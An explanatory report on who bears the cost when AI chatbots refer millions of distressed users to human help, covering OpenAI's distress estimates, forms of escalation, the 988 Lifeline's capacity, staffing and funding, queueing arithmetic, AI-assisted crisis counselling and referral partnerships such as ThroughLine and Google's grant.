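# Who pays for human help when AI chatbots serve millions of people in distress

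## How a chatbot passes a distressed user to a human, and where the cost falls

Some people write to AI chatbots about despair and suicide. The chatbot often tells them to contact a friend, a doctor or a crisis line, which is a free service where trained people answer calls, texts or chats from people in distress. Escalation is any step that moves a distressed user from the chatbot towards a human. The deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, decides when and how escalation happens, but the human the user reaches often works for another organization or, like a friend, isn't employed to help.

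### How many users are in distress

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally high energy with little need for sleep). ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so these rates amount to about 1.2 million users a week for suicide risk and 560,000 for psychosis or mania, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

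ChatGPT's weekly audience has grown by half since October 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put it at more than 900 million in February 2026 but gave no new rate of distress, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put it at 1.2 billion in late September. If the October 2025 rates still hold, the weekly numbers are now about 1.8 million and 840,000. OpenAI warned at the time that its rates might change materially as its methods matured and its users' behaviour shifted, so the newer numbers are rougher than the old ones. They also leave out people who use other companies' chatbots.

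OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and estimated how many users' conversations match them, though a match is not a diagnosis. Because the estimates rely on what people type, they miss anyone who conceals a suicidal plan and may count someone who writes a convincing story about one. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that a system sensitive enough to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations must also tolerate some false positives, which here are conversations flagged as dangerous when the user is not at serious risk. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease.

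Even a detector that rarely flags people by mistake can produce many false alarms. If 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it produces about 1.08 million correct flags and 800,000 false alarms. More than two in five flags would then point to someone who is not at risk. All three inputs are assumptions, and OpenAI's post gives no error rates of this kind. If the chatbot only displays a phone number, a false alarm just adds an unneeded line of text. False alarms become expensive when a person has to read the conversation, and more so when an ambulance is sent.

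Adding up weekly counts doesn't give the number of people in distress over a year, because the same person may be counted in several weeks. If the count stayed at 1.2 million all year, the 52 weekly counts would total 62.4 million, but the number of different people would be somewhere between 1.2 million and 62.4 million. OpenAI has published no annual figure that would settle it. The weekly count is the useful one for staffing, because a person who is suicidal in March and again in April may need help both times.

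Adding the categories together causes a similar problem. Gizmodo combined the suicide and psychosis figures with the 0.15% of users who showed signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot, and arrived at nearly three million people. But OpenAI had noted that some users fall into more than one category, so the sum counts them more than once.

### Five forms of escalation, from a phone number to an ambulance

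Escalation can range from showing the user a line of text to sending police to their home. The table lists the main forms, roughly in order of how much human labour each takes.

| Form of escalation | Who does the work | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The user, then a crisis-line counsellor | The governments and donors that fund the crisis line |
| Warm handoff | A counsellor or clinician on standby | The service's funders, or the deployer if it has a contract |
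| Human review, then a message to a relative | A reviewer, then the relative | The deployer pays the reviewer; nobody pays the relative |
| Human takeover | Trained staff on shift | The deployer |
| Emergency dispatch | Dispatchers, police or ambulance crews, hospital staff | Taxpayers, insurers and sometimes the patient |

A chatbot refers a distressed user by showing a crisis line's number or link, and the user must then make contact. The deployer does almost all of its work at the start, when its engineers train the model and design the banner, and each later display costs almost nothing. In the United States the number is usually 988, a national crisis line funded mostly by federal and state governments, whose counsellors handle millions of contacts a year. Chatbots now seem to refer people to human help more often than they did. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems,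 simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that recent models do markedly more to connect users with human support than older ones such as GPT-4o. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows how often models suggest human help but not how many people act on the suggestion.

In a warm handoff, the deployer connects the user to a waiting human, and the user does not have to start again. Much of the expense comes from the waiting, because a counsellor who must be free at the moment of transfer will spend part of every paid shift idle. OpenAI described in September 2025 how it was making it easier for users to reach emergency services and get expert help, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). But easier access can still mean a referral, such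 as a one-tap link to a busy line, which is much less than a warm handoff.

In human review, a person employed by the deployer or its contractor reads a flagged conversation and decides what to do, which may include messaging the family. OpenAI has such a system for teenagers whose parents have linked accounts. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explained that the company may notify parents in rare cases where its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a similar option for adults, who can name a trusted contact. The deployer pays for the reviewers, so the cost appears in its accounts and it has a reason to keep that cost small. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of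 messages.

After the message, the work passes to the relative, who is unpaid. A mother who gets an alert at midnight may sit up until morning, cancel work and drive her child to a hospital. She can only do this if the alert arrives. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (updated October 2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters, an OpenAI spokesperson disputed the test, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked and that most of the testing had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the institute, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations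 had produced a notification. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts during a crisis may have no working alert that night.

Human takeover means that a person replaces the AI in the conversation. It requires far more staff than review, because the worker has to stay for as long as the user needs to talk. If each of 1.2 million users a week needed one 30-minute takeover, and a full-time worker could handle 30 hours of such conversation a week, the deployer would need 20,000 workers. Reviewing one conversation for each of those users, at an assumed five minutes each, would take about 3,300. Night shifts, several languages and false alarms would raise both numbers, while a stricter threshold for stepping in would lower them. These staffing needs explain why a deployer would not offer takeover voluntarily, and why China's proposal to require it was in effect a requirement to hire.

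Emergency dispatch involves the most people per case. A dispatcher takes the report, a police or ambulance crew travels to the address, and emergency department staff may then look after the person for hours. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that the company alerts the police if a user's messages point to a credible and immediate danger to other people, and that mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. This is a narrower ground for notification than a user's danger to themselves. OpenAI pays for the assessment, while public services pay for whatever follows, including false alarms, which leave the crew unavailable for other calls during the visit.

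### The cost that stays off the deployer's books

Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a company's activity that falls on others and does not appear in its accounts. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river and leaves the town downstream to clean the water.

Suppose a user writes that she wants to die, and the chatbot displays the number of a crisis line. Displaying it costs the deployer a small fraction of a cent. If she calls, the call costs the crisis line $20, assuming a counsellor spends half an hour on the conversation and notes, at $40 an hour including overheads. The deployer's costs are the same whether or not she calls.

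For many users, the cost passed on is a product of four numbers:

cost to the crisis line = users referred × uptake × hours per contact × cost per hour

Uptake is the share of referred users who go on to contact the service. Assuming 1.2 million referrals a week and an uptake of 1%, the crisis line would receive 12,000 contacts a week, which would take 6,000 hours and cost $240,000, or about $12.5 million a year. At an uptake of 5%, the annual cost would be about $62 million. The deployer controls the number of referrals and has some influence on uptake through the chatbot's wording, but it doesn't pay for the resulting contacts.

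This calculation attributes every call to the chatbot, but some of the callers would have rung the crisis line anyway. It should instead compare the calls people make now with the calls the same people would have made without the chatbot. On that comparison, the externality can be a benefit rather than a cost. Suppose that 2% of the 1.2 million would have called without the chatbot, and that only 1% call now because talking to the AI calmed the others. The crisis line then answers 12,000 fewer contacts a week, which saves it $240,000, and nobody pays the company for this benefit.

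A chatbot may also reach people who would never otherwise have called a crisis line. If it persuades a frightened teenager to ring a counsellor for the first time, the line's costs rise, but its funders want to pay for calls like that. Higher costs for the crisis line are therefore a poor measure of harm.

A smaller bill for human help is not always good news. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She died. A crisis line spends nothing on a conversation that stays with the chatbot, but if the conversation ends badly, a family may lose someone. One case cannot show whether she would have told a person if there had been no chatbot. But calls to a crisis line could fall because people feel better or because they have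 stopped looking for human help, and the line could not tell which from its own statistics.

### What people did after talking to an AI in a crisis

There is little evidence on which of these effects is larger. Some of the most direct comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on written accounts from 53 adults in the United States who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. The researchers recruited them in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit, and paid each one $50. They also interviewed 16 experts, six of them practising clinicians and most of the rest advocates for particular communities. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which offers its own chatbot.

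Respondents mostly used AI when human help was unavailable or felt out of reach. About a third (32%) had no professional or peer available at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. One clinician noted in an interview that crises can happen outside a therapist's office hours. Another 33% feared being judged, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. When someone with nobody to talk to at two in the morning uses a chatbot, this does not reduce a counsellor's workload unless the person would otherwise have contacted a crisis line, and over half of the respondents had never tried one.

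Afterwards, 60% took a step that clinicians would recommend: 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers read as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. No respondent reported contacting a crisis line after the conversation, even where the chatbot had repeatedly recommended it. One said they grew frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". In this small group, the human work that followed fell to therapists, friends and families rather than crisis lines.

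These results call for caution. The respondents volunteered, and the survey included only people who had used AI in a crisis, so there is no comparison group of people in crisis who had not used it. Respondents described their conversations from memory, and the researchers did not ask for transcripts. Nobody under 18 took part, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. Only four of the 53 said they had been actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, whereas OpenAI's 0.15% is meant to capture explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The results do make it plausible that chatbots calm some people and help others approach a human, but they cannot show how often this happens across a billion users.

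The experts stressed that contact with other people remains essential, and Ajmani and colleagues concluded that a phone number alone is a weak form of help. They recommend "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user choose whom to contact and work out what to say, while keeping referral as one option among several. The deployer would pay for the computing power used in the extra minutes of chat. If the method works, more users will seek human help, and someone other than the deployer will have to supply the additional time.

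Referrals could still add to crisis lines' workload, even though none of the 53 people surveyed had called one. Even if the 53 were a random sample of users and had all seen a referral, a true uptake of 5.5% would produce a sample with no callers one time in twenty. Among 1.2 million referred users a week, that rate would mean 66,000 contacts, or 33,000 hours of counsellors' time at half an hour each.

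## The 988 Lifeline: how much spare capacity a national crisis line has

A chatbot user in the United States who acts on a referral usually reaches the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which takes calls, texts and web chats day and night for free. 988 is a network of more than 200 independent centres run by states, local governments and private organisations. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), part of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees the network and pays a non-profit, Vibrant Emotional Health, to run the shared systems. How many more people the network could help depends on how many counsellors are free when they get in touch, and on who would pay for more counsellors.

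### How a call or text finds a counsellor

*Suicide Prevention* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress released in July, gives the fullest public account of the network. A caller first hears a greeting and a menu with separate options for veterans and Spanish speakers. The system then sends the call to a local centre based on the caller's approximate location. If nobody there answers within about two minutes, the call moves to a national backup centre. Texts and chats usually go to a shared portal, where any free counsellor in the person's state can pick them up. If nobody does within five minutes, they move to a national pool.

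The time limits are a compromise, because a local counsellor is more likely to know the nearby clinics and mobile crisis teams, but a backup counsellor is more likely to be free. The system matches texts by the phone's area code, so a student texting from Oregon with an Ohio number is matched with Ohio. SAMHSA plans to switch to approximate location by April 2027.

988's backup centres work only in English, so a call or text in Spanish stays in its queue however long the wait. GAO found that the answer rate for Spanish chats fell from about 99% in July 2023 to 76% in September 2025. SAMHSA officials attributed the drop in the final months of that period to staffing, because the centre with the most Spanish text and chat counsellors had left the service and another had cut its hours to save money.

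Another menu option, for LGBTQ+ young people, closed in July 2025 when its federal funding ran out. It had received almost 70,000 contacts in June, its last full month before closing. The option was working again by October 2026, according to the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI, 2026).

### Demand, answer rates and waiting times

In September 2025 the network received about 673,000 contacts (460,000 calls, 120,000 texts and 93,000 chats), roughly 90% more than in July 2022, when 988 opened. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, put monthly volume at close to or above 700,000 in many months since late 2025. The March 2026 figure was 15% higher than a year earlier. These totals include repeat contacts from the same people, and officials in one state told GAO that a few individuals call hundreds of times a week.

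The phone service has held up well under this growth. Counsellors answered about 83% of calls in July 2022 and 90% in September 2025, and the average wait stayed between 31 and 39 seconds in every month. Still, about 46,000 calls went unanswered in September 2025. Not all of those callers hung up because of the wait, since some people change their minds and some connections fail.

The text and chat services have been much less steady. Depending on the month, counsellors answered between 82% and 100% of texts and between 70% and 99% of chats, and the average wait for a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. The closest thing to a test of a sudden wave of referrals came in June and July 2024, when outside advertising campaigns and system improvements brought in many more texts and chats. Nobody had planned staffing for that many people, and answer rates fell while waits lengthened.

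Texting also takes far more of a counsellor's time. In September 2025 the average call lasted 14 minutes, the average chat 30 and the average text conversation 53, mostly because people pause between messages. If counsellors had answered every contact that month, calls would have taken about 107,000 hours of conversation and texts about 106,000, although there were nearly four times as many calls. Texts would take fewer paid hours than that, because some counsellors handle more than one written conversation at once. But a "text 988" button in a chatbot could still create more work per user than a "call" button, and chatbot users may prefer it because they are already typing.

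National averages also hide large differences between states. Call answer rates in September 2025 ranged from 57% to 100%. In states with local text services, the share of texts that local counsellors answered ranged from 6% to 95%. In California, providers reported that 65% of the state's crisis chats and texts went to other states in 2025 because it had too few counsellors, according to LAist's *With demand up and funding down, California suicide and crisis centers struggle* (2026). The state's largest centre, Didi Hirsch in Los Angeles, handled more than 246,000 contacts that year, about 43,000 more than the year before. Supporters in the state legislature were asking for another $37 million. For someone who texts at night, a backup counsellor in another state is much better than no reply, but is unlikely to know which local clinic is open in the morning.

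### How many counsellors the centres have

Until recently, nobody had published staffing numbers for the whole network. Matthews, Holliday and colleagues (2026) surveyed the centres for *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*, a study in JAMA Network Open led by researchers at the think tank RAND. They invited one leader from each of the 206 centres to answer 34 questions between May and July 2025, and 159 (77%) did.

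The typical centre is small. Half of the centres had 20 counsellors or fewer, and an average of nine were on duty during a shift, though a few very large centres raise that average. Most centres (83%) also answer other lines, such as a county crisis number. At those centres, 988 accounted for an average of 45% of contacts, so a counsellor counted as available for 988 may be busy with a call to another line.

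Of the 144 leaders who answered the question on ideal staffing, 102 (71%) wanted more counsellors than they had. Getting the resources to hire was at least slightly difficult for 89% of leaders, and very difficult for one in five. Leaders also reported trouble staffing for the number of contacts they received, with 87% having some trouble but only 9% having great trouble. They have an interest in reporting a shortage because they apply for the money. Even so, officials in all 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed named staffing and funding as key to answering on time. In three of them, officials said that limited funds had stopped, or might stop, centres from hiring to meet rising demand.

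### Why waits grow suddenly when a line is nearly full

A crisis line that is keeping up with demand can fail when demand rises only slightly. Suppose 60 people contact a line each hour and each conversation takes 20 minutes. Those conversations would keep 20 counsellors busy without a break, so a line with 22 on duty keeps up. If demand rises by 10%, to 66 contacts an hour, all 22 are busy all the time. Any cluster of calls then adds to a queue that they have no spare time to clear, and waits grow until enough people give up.

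Even 22 counsellors would give poor service before the rise, because people don't call at even intervals. Five may ring in the same minute, followed by nobody for ten. Call centres estimate the resulting waits with a standard formula called Erlang C:

average wait = chance of having to wait × length of a conversation ÷ spare counsellors

"Spare counsellors" means the number on duty minus the number that the average load keeps busy. With 26 on duty and a load of 20, six are spare and the chance of having to wait is about 14%, so the average wait is 0.14 × 20 ÷ 6, or roughly half a minute. The table applies the formula to several cases, on the assumption that contacts arrive at random around a steady average, conversation lengths vary widely around 20 minutes, and nobody hangs up.

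| Contacts an hour | Counsellors on duty | Time counsellors spend in conversation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22 | 91% | 5.7 minutes |
| 66 | 22 | 100% | Grows until people give up |
| 60 | 26 | 77% | 29 seconds |
| 66 | 26 | 85% | 95 seconds |
| 72 | 26 | 92% | 6 minutes |

This imaginary line needs 26 counsellors to match the half-minute wait for callers to 988, and they spend almost a quarter of their paid time waiting for calls. That idle time lets callers get through quickly, though it looks like waste to an accountant. When demand rises by 10%, the average wait more than triples, and a 20% rise makes it twelve times as long.

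Small centres need proportionally more spare capacity. If nine counsellors were busy for the same 77% of the time, the average wait would be about three and a half minutes instead of 29 seconds, since a few simultaneous calls can occupy all of them. Sharing calls across a larger group shortens the wait at no extra cost. This is the argument for a national backup pool, although callers lose the benefit of local knowledge.

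Keeping one chair filled day and night takes about five employees. If a full-time worker is paid for 40 hours a week and has 34 available for answering contacts after holidays, sick leave, training and breaks, covering all 168 hours in a week takes 168 ÷ 34, or 4.9, employees. Filling the 26 chairs in the example around the clock would take nearly 130 people, though a real line would schedule fewer at quiet hours. Centres can't hire them at short notice. Officials in one state told GAO that high turnover, combined with slow recruitment and training, affected how quickly their centres could answer.

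### Federal money and the cost of a contact

The federal government funds 988 mainly through two streams, one for the organisation that runs the network and one for the states. Vibrant's original five-year agreement to run the network, worth $635.7 million, ran until the end of September 2026. In January 2026 SAMHSA invited bids for the next agreement, offering a maximum of $231 million a year for up to five years. In May SAMHSA (2026) announced that Vibrant had won again, with an award of $255 million. SAMHSA did not explain in the announcement why the award is higher than the yearly maximum.

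The agreements with states had the same expiry date. Since 2023 they had provided $354.7 million to 47 states, the District of Columbia and five territories for hiring, training and technology. State officials worried about losing them, and one state told GAO that it would have to shorten its centre's hours and phase out texts and chats. SAMHSA replaced the agreements without a gap in funding. Its *988 State and Territory Local Capacity Building* (2026) offered $211.1 million in new agreements lasting up to three years, and HHS announced awards of $205.8 million on 8 September, three weeks before the old funding ended. Funding for each later year still depends on Congress. As of March 2026, only about half of the states had passed appropriations or set up dedicated funding for their local services, in some cases through a fee on phone bills.

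The federal office that coordinates the 988 Lifeline has shrunk as the service has grown. It went from 24 employees to 18 during the 2025 fiscal year, and SAMHSA had not filled the vacancies by February 2026, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026).

Federal support for 988 comes to about $437 million a year, assuming that the $205.8 million covers one year and using $231 million for the network administrator. 988 received more than 8 million contacts in 2025, so that is about $55 per contact. This is only the federal share, and some of it pays for expenses such as routing software and training. GAO reported the contacts and the awards but not a cost per contact.

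Kansas publishes enough data to estimate how much the state spends per contact. The Kansas 988 Coordinating Council's *988 Coordinating Council Report* (2026) describes a state fund of $10 million a year and lists 56,758 calls, texts and chats from January to November 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 61,900, which works out to about $160 for each contact that reached the state's queue. Kansas counsellors answered about nine in ten of the calls but fewer than two in three of the texts, so the cost per contact answered within the state was closer to $200. Both estimates assume that Kansas spent the whole $10 million, although any unspent money goes back to the treasury. Including federal grants would raise both estimates.

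The Lawrence Journal-World's *HeadQuarters Kansas has fully transitioned to 988* (2026) reported that the centre, in Lawrence, has a 2026 budget of $4 million, of which the state provides $3.65 million. The centre handled about 25,100 contacts in the first nine months of 2025, including those to a local line whose callers can now press a button to reach 988. At that rate it would handle about 33,500 in the full year, at a cost of about $120 each. Because this divides a 2026 budget by 2025 contacts, the true cost per contact is somewhat lower if demand has kept rising.

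These costs are six to ten times the $20 assumed earlier for half an hour of a counsellor's time. Most of the difference has to cover night shifts when hardly anyone calls, as well as supervisors, training, technology and the building. HeadQuarters Kansas receives fewer than four contacts an hour on average. Even if each took 40 minutes, fewer than three counsellors would be talking at once on average, while $4 million would pay for 11 people around the clock at an assumed $40 an hour.

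A large shared pool of counsellors can be much cheaper. Staffing the 26 chairs in the queueing example with five employees each, at the same $40 an hour, would cost about $10.8 million a year and serve some 526,000 contacts. That is about $21 per contact, including the time counsellors spend waiting for contacts but excluding management and technology. The cost of one more referral therefore depends on which centre receives it. A quiet centre in Kansas can take an extra call for almost nothing because the counsellor is already there. A full centre has to hire, and until it does, other callers wait longer.

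Whether $160 is expensive depends on what a contact achieves. KFF describes a study that found about 11% fewer suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 after 988 launched than earlier trends projected. The study had no control group because 988 covered the whole country. States were also expanding other crisis services in the same years, including mobile teams, whose workload grew by 40% compared with 2022. Across all ages, suicide deaths fell only modestly in 2024, and provisional figures for 2025 show little further change. Non-firearm suicides have fallen every year since 2022, while firearm suicides have kept rising. I would not credit the whole 11% to the phone line, but even a small part of it would be worth far more than the line costs.

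### How many contacts chatbots could add

Based on OpenAI's October 2025 rate, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. If 15% of them are in the United States, that is 180,000 a week, or about 780,000 user-weeks a month, where a user-week is one person counted in one week. This is slightly more than 988's monthly volume of roughly 700,000. The next table shows how many contacts would result at different levels of uptake. Its second row uses the 1.8 million users a week that the same rate would imply for ChatGPT's larger audience in late 2026.

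| Weekly users at risk, worldwide | US user-weeks a month | Contacts at 1% uptake | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 780,000 | 7,800 | 39,000 | 156,000 |
| 1.8 million | 1,170,000 | 11,700 | 58,500 | 234,000 |

Every number here depends on three assumptions: the US share is 15%, each user at risk sees one referral a week, and everyone who acts on a referral chooses 988. The uptake rates are only illustrative. Ajmani and colleagues found that none of their 53 respondents had called a crisis line afterwards, so 20% looks high.

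For the first row, an uptake of 5% would add nearly 6% to current volume. In the queueing example, a rise of that size lengthens waits, but the line still works. An uptake of 20% would add 22%, more than the 20% rise that pushed the average wait to six minutes. The workload also depends on the form of contact. The 39,000 people would need about 9,100 hours of conversation a month if they all called and about 34,000 if they all texted.

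At 5% uptake, the year's 468,000 extra contacts would cost about $9 million at $20 each, or about $75 million at the Kansas rate of $160. At 20% uptake, they would cost from $37 million to $300 million, and the upper figure exceeds the yearly federal budget for running the network. The true cost is probably nearer the lower end if the network can send most of the extra contacts to large centres with counsellors on duty at the right hours, and nearer the upper end if it has to add shifts at many small ones.

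Some of these contacts may already be in 988's totals, because ChatGPT was giving users crisis numbers before OpenAI published its estimate. The growth in 988's volume puts a rough ceiling on how many were added recently. Monthly contacts rose 15% in a year to about 700,000, an increase of some 90,000 from all causes. If ChatGPT had produced the whole increase, its uptake would have risen by about 12 percentage points. The true rise could have been higher, because the closure of the LGBTQ+ option was reducing the total over the same period and may have hidden growth from elsewhere. Even so, a sudden 20% uptake would probably have been noticeable in the totals.

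988's main statistics don't show where people found the number. SAMHSA primarily tracks how many contacts arrive, how many of them counsellors answer and how long people wait. SAMHSA officials attributed the growth since 2022 to advertising, a shorter questionnaire before chats, and seasonal patterns. State officials also mentioned natural disasters and high-profile suicides. GAO did not list chatbots among the causes, but its auditors interviewed the states between June and August 2025, a few months before OpenAI revealed how many of its users were in distress. 988 could find out inexpensively by adding one optional question, "Where did you get this number?", to the questionnaire that people already fill in before a chat. Deployers could help by using a separate web link for their referrals, which would let Vibrant count the people who arrive without learning who they are.

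### AI inside the crisis line

AI can also help crisis lines make better use of the counsellors they have. One approach is triage, in which software estimates how urgent each contact is and moves the most urgent to the front of the queue. Triage by itself adds no capacity, so other people wait longer when urgent contacts are moved ahead of them.

The queueing example shows the size of that trade-off. With 66 contacts an hour and 26 counsellors, the average wait is 95 seconds. If the software correctly marked one contact in ten as urgent, urgent callers would wait about 16 seconds and the others 104. That seems worthwhile, since an urgent caller whom the software missed would wait only nine seconds longer than with no triage. At 72 contacts an hour, the urgent group would wait 30 seconds and the rest over six and a half minutes. A person at serious risk whom the software put in the wrong group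 would then wait thirteen times as long as one it recognised. Triage is therefore most useful, and its errors most dangerous, when the line has too few staff.

Shorter conversations create capacity. If each contact took 18 minutes instead of 20, the line could handle 66 contacts an hour with slightly less work than 60 take now. The saving could be largest in written conversations, where software can draft replies. Based on 988's September 2025 figures, shortening text conversations by a tenth would free about 10,600 hours a month, more than the 9,100 hours needed for 39,000 additional calls.

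*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant of this kind on a free WhatsApp crisis line in India. A single organisation with more than 200 counsellors runs the line, while 988 depends on over 200 separate centres. The Indian line therefore avoids 988's problem of passing people between local and national centres, but it also lacks the local centres that can tell an American caller where to go next. Its counsellors, who include volunteers and full-time staff, work in writing, and some handle up to three people at once.

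From March 2025 a counsellor on the Indian line could press a button during a conversation to get a draft reply, then send, change or discard it. The researchers interviewed 20 counsellors, watched eight sessions and surveyed people who had used the assistant for at least a month. Of the 56 who responded, 98% found it helpful, 80% thought it made them more efficient and 79% reported less stress. They most often valued its help with phrasing. Some also said it caught details they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband.

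These are opinions, mostly from people who had kept using the tool. Pham and colleagues did not measure whether conversations got shorter, whether counsellors took on more of them or whether clients did better, so a funder can't use the study to estimate how many more contacts the line could handle. Counsellors' edits also suggest that the drafts have limits. In the nearly 28,000 messages that they substantially edited, counsellors removed a question in 55% of cases and an expression of empathy in a third. Several felt that the assistant jumped to coping techniques before the client had finished explaining, which would save time but make the conversation less helpful.

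Counsellors disagreed most about high-risk conversations. Only 45% of those with less than six months' experience agreed that the assistant helped keep clients safe, against 86% of those with more than three years. One newer counsellor preferred to give high-risk clients full attention and write replies unaided. Others feared that relying on drafts would leave them without the skills to take phone calls, where they would have no drafts. If a crisis line used the tool to fill shifts faster, its counsellors could come to depend on it.

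Even when the counsellor had used no AI, 1.5% of clients suspected they were talking to a machine, and the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Earlier research on the same line found that about a fifth of clients who suspected this said outright that they wanted a human. Someone whom a chatbot has just told to seek human help may leave the conversation if the counsellor also sounds like a chatbot.

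## Referral partnerships: what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

Chatbots have users all over the world, so referring people to 988, the US crisis line, isn't enough. Someone in Osaka or Lagos needs a local service in a language she speaks, and lists of such services go out of date as crisis lines change their hours, move their websites or close. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired the same small company, ThroughLine, to deal with this. They are paying it to help users find a counsellor. The counsellor's time is a separate expense, which Google has also promised some money towards.

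### What ThroughLine sells

ThroughLine keeps a directory of 1,600 crisis lines in 180 countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, is a former youth worker who runs the firm from his home in rural New Zealand. When a chatbot detects a possible crisis, it sends the user to ThroughLine, which finds a human service nearby.

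ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* describes several forms in which customers can use the directory. The simplest are a ready-made web page and a small panel that customers paste into their own sites. Customers with engineers can instead have their software request the listings and display them in their own design. ThroughLine also offers FirstStep, an AI guide that asks what is wrong and then suggests a crisis line, a self-help resource or one of the platform's own safety features. ThroughLine promotes FirstStep partly as a way to resolve some concerns immediately, so that fewer reach the customer's staff.

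Most of the human labour in the product goes into checking crisis services. ThroughLine scores each service on a nine-point system and lists only those that pass at least the seventh stage. A service must be free, confidential and available without an appointment, and a human must answer. ThroughLine's staff get the details from the crisis lines themselves, test selected numbers and links, and correct entries daily. They also ask the services to agree to standards of care, such as not judging the people who call. A deployer could do this itself, but it would need people who can tell a working crisis line in Peru from an abandoned website. Mistakes matter because someone who has worked up the courage to call and reaches a dead number may not try another.

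Some countries have no crisis line for a directory to list. ThroughLine estimates that only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have one, and that up to 52 countries have legal restrictions on suicide, which can stop a crisis line from opening. In a country without one, even good software may give a user only a link to a service abroad, or nothing at all.

ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, both use the directory for referral rather than for warm handoffs. OpenAI explains in *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* that crisis lines are independent organisations and that it does not share conversations with them. This protects users' privacy, but someone who has spent an hour explaining herself to ChatGPT must start again with the counsellor. If the line is busy, OpenAI advises users to keep trying or to switch to text or chat.

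Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Its *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a detection system, separate from the chatbot, that triggers a banner, which then does not reappear for about two hours. Besides crisis lines, the banner can offer a digital safety plan from Koko, a non-profit. The plan is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. It takes about five minutes to fill in, and Anthropic suggests doing so while waiting for a counsellor, which gives the person something helpful to do without using the crisis line's time.

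### Whether the money reaches the people who answer

The contracts are not public. OpenAI confirmed to reporters that it works with ThroughLine but declined to say more, and Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond. ThroughLine sells subscriptions without advertising a price. Neither its documentation nor the help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic mention any payment to crisis lines for taking referrals. On the published evidence, the subscription buys listings, software and advice, and crisis lines receive no payment for the extra callers, though a private contract could include one.

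Nobody in the referral chain promises that a counsellor will answer. In its *Terms of Service* (2024), ThroughLine accepts no liability for losses from relying on the crisis lines it lists, and it caps its total liability to a user at $100. Large customers have probably negotiated their own terms. But ThroughLine doesn't run the crisis lines, so a promise to answer within two minutes would be worth little unless someone also paid for the staff to keep it.

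ThroughLine is a business with investors, and the venture capital firm Blackbird lists it among its companies. To grow, it needs more platforms to sign up, and new laws help it attract them. A banner above ThroughLine's *Privacy Policy* (2026) offers a free guide to complying with SB 243, the California law on chatbots and suicide. Each new customer adds to ThroughLine's income and can send more people to the same crisis lines without increasing those crisis lines' income.

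ThroughLine can still be a good use of money. Its directory gives crisis lines free publicity, and anyone can search it on the public site Find A Helpline, which the subscriptions presumably help to maintain. But publicity helps a crisis line only if it has counsellors available to answer.

### Google's $30 million

On 7 April 2026, Google announced that Google.org, its philanthropic arm, will give $30 million over three years to help crisis lines around the world expand their capacity (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). On the same day, Google introduced a "one-touch" panel in its chatbot, Gemini. When a conversation indicates a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, the panel lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line, or visit its website. The option to seek help then stays on the screen for the rest of the conversation.

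Google describes the panel as an immediate connection, but the user still has to press the button and wait in the ordinary queue, so it is a referral rather than a warm handoff. The panel is much easier to act on than a phone number in the middle of a paragraph, so it should raise uptake, as intended. Higher uptake could also increase crisis lines' costs.

The grant comes to $10 million a year if Google spreads it evenly. How large that is depends on what one compares it with.

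| Funding | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Google's grant to crisis lines worldwide | $10 million |
| The most SAMHSA offered for running the 988 network | $231 million |
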